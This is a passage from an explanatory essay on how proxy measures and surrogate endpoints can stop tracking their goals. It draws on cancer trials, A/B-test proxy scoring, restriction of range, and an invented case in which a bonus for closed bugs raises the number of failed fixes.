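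Yet treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably delay recurrence. Across the trials, the effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in the effect on recurrence (R² = 0.03, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.25). Critics objected that there were only 12 trials and that they compared very different treatments, which are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure. But the strong link among individual patients does not show that a treatment that increases complete responses will also delay recurrence, because healthier patients tend to do better on both measures whatever treatment they receive.

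A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome because people act on it. A doctor who finds remaining cancer may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, patients who started on the weaker drug catch up, and the early difference between drugs no longer predicts survival. Buyse and colleagues think this may be the most important of the causes they discuss. Something similar could happen in software if maintainers reviewed patches more strictly when they came from the tool with the lower pass rate. The merged code from both tools might then be equally good, even if the tool with the lower pass rate really was worse.

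In other cases, such as early HER2-positive breast cancer, a treatment's effect on the time patients live without a recurrence is strongly linked to its effect on survival, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials. Using recurrence-free time as a surrogate for survival could roughly halve the time until a trial has results.

A good surrogate can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent guide to survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. The ranges of uncertainty do not overlap, so the decline is probably real. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it came from the growing number of effective treatments available after progression, which would make the measure less informative even if no one gamed it.

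### Many past experiments online

Technology companies have an advantage over medical researchers because they run far more trials. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. It may want to know whether a new version keeps people subscribing for a year, but it usually has to decide within weeks. If it has records of many past tests, it can check whether versions that raised an early measure, such as visits, also kept more people subscribing for a year.

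Zhang and colleagues compared predictions based on the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests at Netflix with outcomes after 63 days. According to the summary of their work in *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026), the predictions were 95% consistent with the later outcomes. The proxy was useful, but the 63-day results supported launching only 79% of the versions that the predictions favoured.

PROXIMA itself is a method for scoring a proxy on past experiments. It combines three components, each between 0 and 1:

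- Correlation, C: how closely the proxy's treatment effects follow the long-run effects across experiments, rescaled so that a correlation of −1 becomes 0 and a correlation of 1 stays at 1.
- Directional accuracy, DA: the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign, so that both favour the same decision.
- Fragility, FR: the share of user groups in which the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-run effect.

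The score is R = 0.6C + 0.2DA + 0.2(1 − FR). Amudala tested it on two public datasets. One has about 14 million records from an advertising trial, with visits as the proxy and conversions (such as purchases) as the long-run outcome. The other covers 7,176 users of a video service, with early use as the proxy and total watch time or retention as the outcome. The table shows the results for the best proxy.

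| | Advertising | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experiments | 50 | 30 |
| C (raw correlation) | 0.71 (0.42) | 0.61 (0.22) |
| Directional accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Score, R | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Decisions based on this proxy agreed with the long-run outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. But launching every change regardless of the data would have scored the same, because the long-run outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. The experiments included at most one harmful change, which is too few to show that the proxy can catch them.

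The advertising experiments are also random slices of a single trial. Every slice tested the same advertising, so the true effects hardly differ between slices, and the correlation mostly reflects chance variation. This probably explains why one measure had a slightly negative correlation with the outcome but led to the right decision every time, while another had a slightly positive correlation but never led to the right one. Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments miss the variety of real ones and recommends a test on companies' own archives.

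The check on user groups is meant to catch a proxy that works for some users but fails for others. In Amudala's example, longer watch time may be a good sign among new users but a sign of fatigue among heavy users, who later leave. The check can miss this failure because it compares each group's proxy with the long-run effect on all users, not on that group. Suppose a new version increases watch time in both groups, keeps many new users, and drives away a few heavy ones. Watch time rises among heavy users and the long-run effect on all users is positive, so the check misses the proxy's failure among heavy users.

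The check can also make the opposite error. If heavy users watch less and also leave, the proxy is right about them, but the check flags them because the overall effect is positive. Amudala chose to compare groups with the overall effect because a company has to decide whether to launch for everyone. To find where its proxy fails, a company should compare each group's proxy with that group's own long-run results. It should also allow for the number of groups, because with many small groups some signs will differ by chance.

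### Why correlation drops among top scorers

Companies often notice that a proxy predicts less well among their best tools or employees than it once did among all of them. This can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. As in the theory of selection, let the proxy be the goal plus a discrepancy, and suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation between proxy and goal across all cases is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table shows the effect of keeping only the cases with the highest proxy scores.

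| Cases kept | Correlation of proxy and goal | Extra goal per extra point of proxy | Average goal, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Among the top 1%, the correlation is less than half its original value, yet these cases are excellent by the standard of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi class this outcome as "benign". The correlation falls because proxy scores in the top 1% vary only 31% as much as they do overall, which statisticians call restriction of range.

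The third column is more informative. It gives the slope, which is how much the goal rises on average for each extra point of proxy. Selecting cases by their proxy scores leaves the slope at 0.5, because the average goal value at each proxy score stays the same. A plot of the top 1% would show a short, scattered cloud of points around the same line as before.

A correlation can also stay high while the goal falls. Suppose a bonus leads every developer to rush, and they all produce fewer sound fixes. Those who close the most bugs may still produce the most sound fixes, so the correlation across developers hardly changes. Correlation doesn't depend on averages, so it can't detect a fall that affects everyone equally. For both reasons, a moving-window correlation such as Sahoo and Shenk's can't serve as an alarm by itself.

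### Signs of breakdown, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks four signs that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal.

| Sign | Data needed | Main rival explanation | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower correlation | Proxy and goal for the same cases, before and after | The proxy scores cover a narrower range | Compare slopes, or compare cases from the same range of scores |
| Changed slope | The same, with a good spread of proxy scores | The mix of cases has changed | Compare similar cases from each period |
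| Flat goal while the proxy rises | The goal, measured the same way at two or more times | The benefit comes later, or the sample is too small to show it | Wait longer, and work out how large a change the data could have missed |
| Falling goal when someone deliberately raises the proxy | The goal in randomly chosen groups, with and without the push | The method used to raise the proxy did the harm | Raise the proxy in a different way |

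A changed slope is stronger evidence than a lower correlation because selection by proxy score can lower the correlation but doesn't change the slope. If the slope drops from 0.8 to 0.4, though, the goal still rises with the proxy, but half as fast. The slope can also shrink when people start recording the proxy carelessly, because random errors in the proxy always flatten the line. Analysts should also check the line's height. If a closed bug used to have a 95% chance of staying fixed and now has a 75% chance at every level of output, the proxy has lost value even if the slope across developers looks normal.

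People often claim that a goal stayed flat because they found no statistically significant difference. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 patches from each of two periods and finds 80% sound both times. The margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, so quality could have changed a good deal. With 500 patches from each period, the margin is about 5 points. Even a large sample can't rule out that gains in the proxy did improve the goal but something else offset the improvement. For example, a team may be solving harder bugs than last year. A comparison group that faced the same conditions without the push on the proxy can help settle this.

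Only the fourth sign shows that raising the proxy in a particular way does harm. The heart trial showed such harm, but it could not show whether suppressing the beats caused it or the two drugs did so in some other way. Doctors didn't need to know which to stop prescribing the drugs, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to keep using the proxy. If several unrelated methods of raising the proxy all harm the goal, the problem is probably the proxy itself.

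### Six months of closed and reopened bugs

In an invented example, the manager of a repair team introduces a bonus for closed bugs at the start of April. In the table, a bug counts as reopened if somebody reports within 30 days that the fix did not work. The window is the same for every bug because otherwise the June fixes would look better just from having had less time to fail.

| Month | Closed | Reopened | Stayed closed |
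|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| February | 104 | 6 | 98 |
| March | 96 | 5 | 91 |
| April | 120 | 17 | 103 |
| May | 135 | 33 | 102 |
| June | 150 | 55 | 95 |

The correlation between bugs closed and bugs that stayed closed falls from almost 1 in the first three months to −0.92 in the last three, but three points of pure noise would give a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The early correlation is also partly built in, since the number that stayed closed is the number closed minus a few. The monthly totals vary more after April than before, so restriction of range does not explain the change.

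The slope falls from about 0.9 to −0.3, which would mean that every ten extra closed bugs now go with three fewer lasting fixes. The new slope comes from the same six points, so it is no more reliable. Figures for each developer would give the manager many more points and a much better estimate, if the developers work on similar bugs.

The quarterly totals are firmer evidence. The team closed 300 bugs before the bonus and 405 after it, a rise of 35%. The number that stayed closed rose from 284 to 300. If each total varies by chance about as much as a count of independent events would, the true change in bugs that stayed closed could be between a loss of about 30 and a gain of about 60. This is consistent with that number levelling off, but it doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss. The rise in reopened bugs, from 5% to 26% of those closed, is far too large to be due to chance.

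The rise may have an innocent explanation, such as bugs becoming harder in April or users becoming quicker to complain. Comparing the team with a similar one that had no bonus would help to test both. If the other team's reopening rate stayed near 5% through June, a company-wide change is unlikely. The manager could also ask an experienced developer to grade a random sample of fixes from both quarters without knowing the dates. This would show whether the fixes had got worse or only the complaints had increased.

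If the goal is the number of bugs that stay fixed, the figures show no fall. The bonus produced 16 more lasting fixes and 89 more failed ones, so it reduced the net value of the team's work if each failed fix loses more than 18% of what a lasting one is worth. For a lasting fix worth four hours of a developer's time, that is about 43 minutes. Net value therefore probably fell while the number of fixes rose, but the manager has only a before-and-after comparison for one team.

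A company with twenty such teams could get better evidence by withdrawing the bonus from ten of them, chosen at random. If failed fixes became rarer in those ten and stayed common in the others, the bonus would be the cause. The company could also try to raise output without using a bonus, for instance by buying faster machines to run the tests. If teams then closed more bugs and the reopening rate stayed near 5%, the count of closed bugs would still be a usable measure, as long as nobody's pay depended on it.
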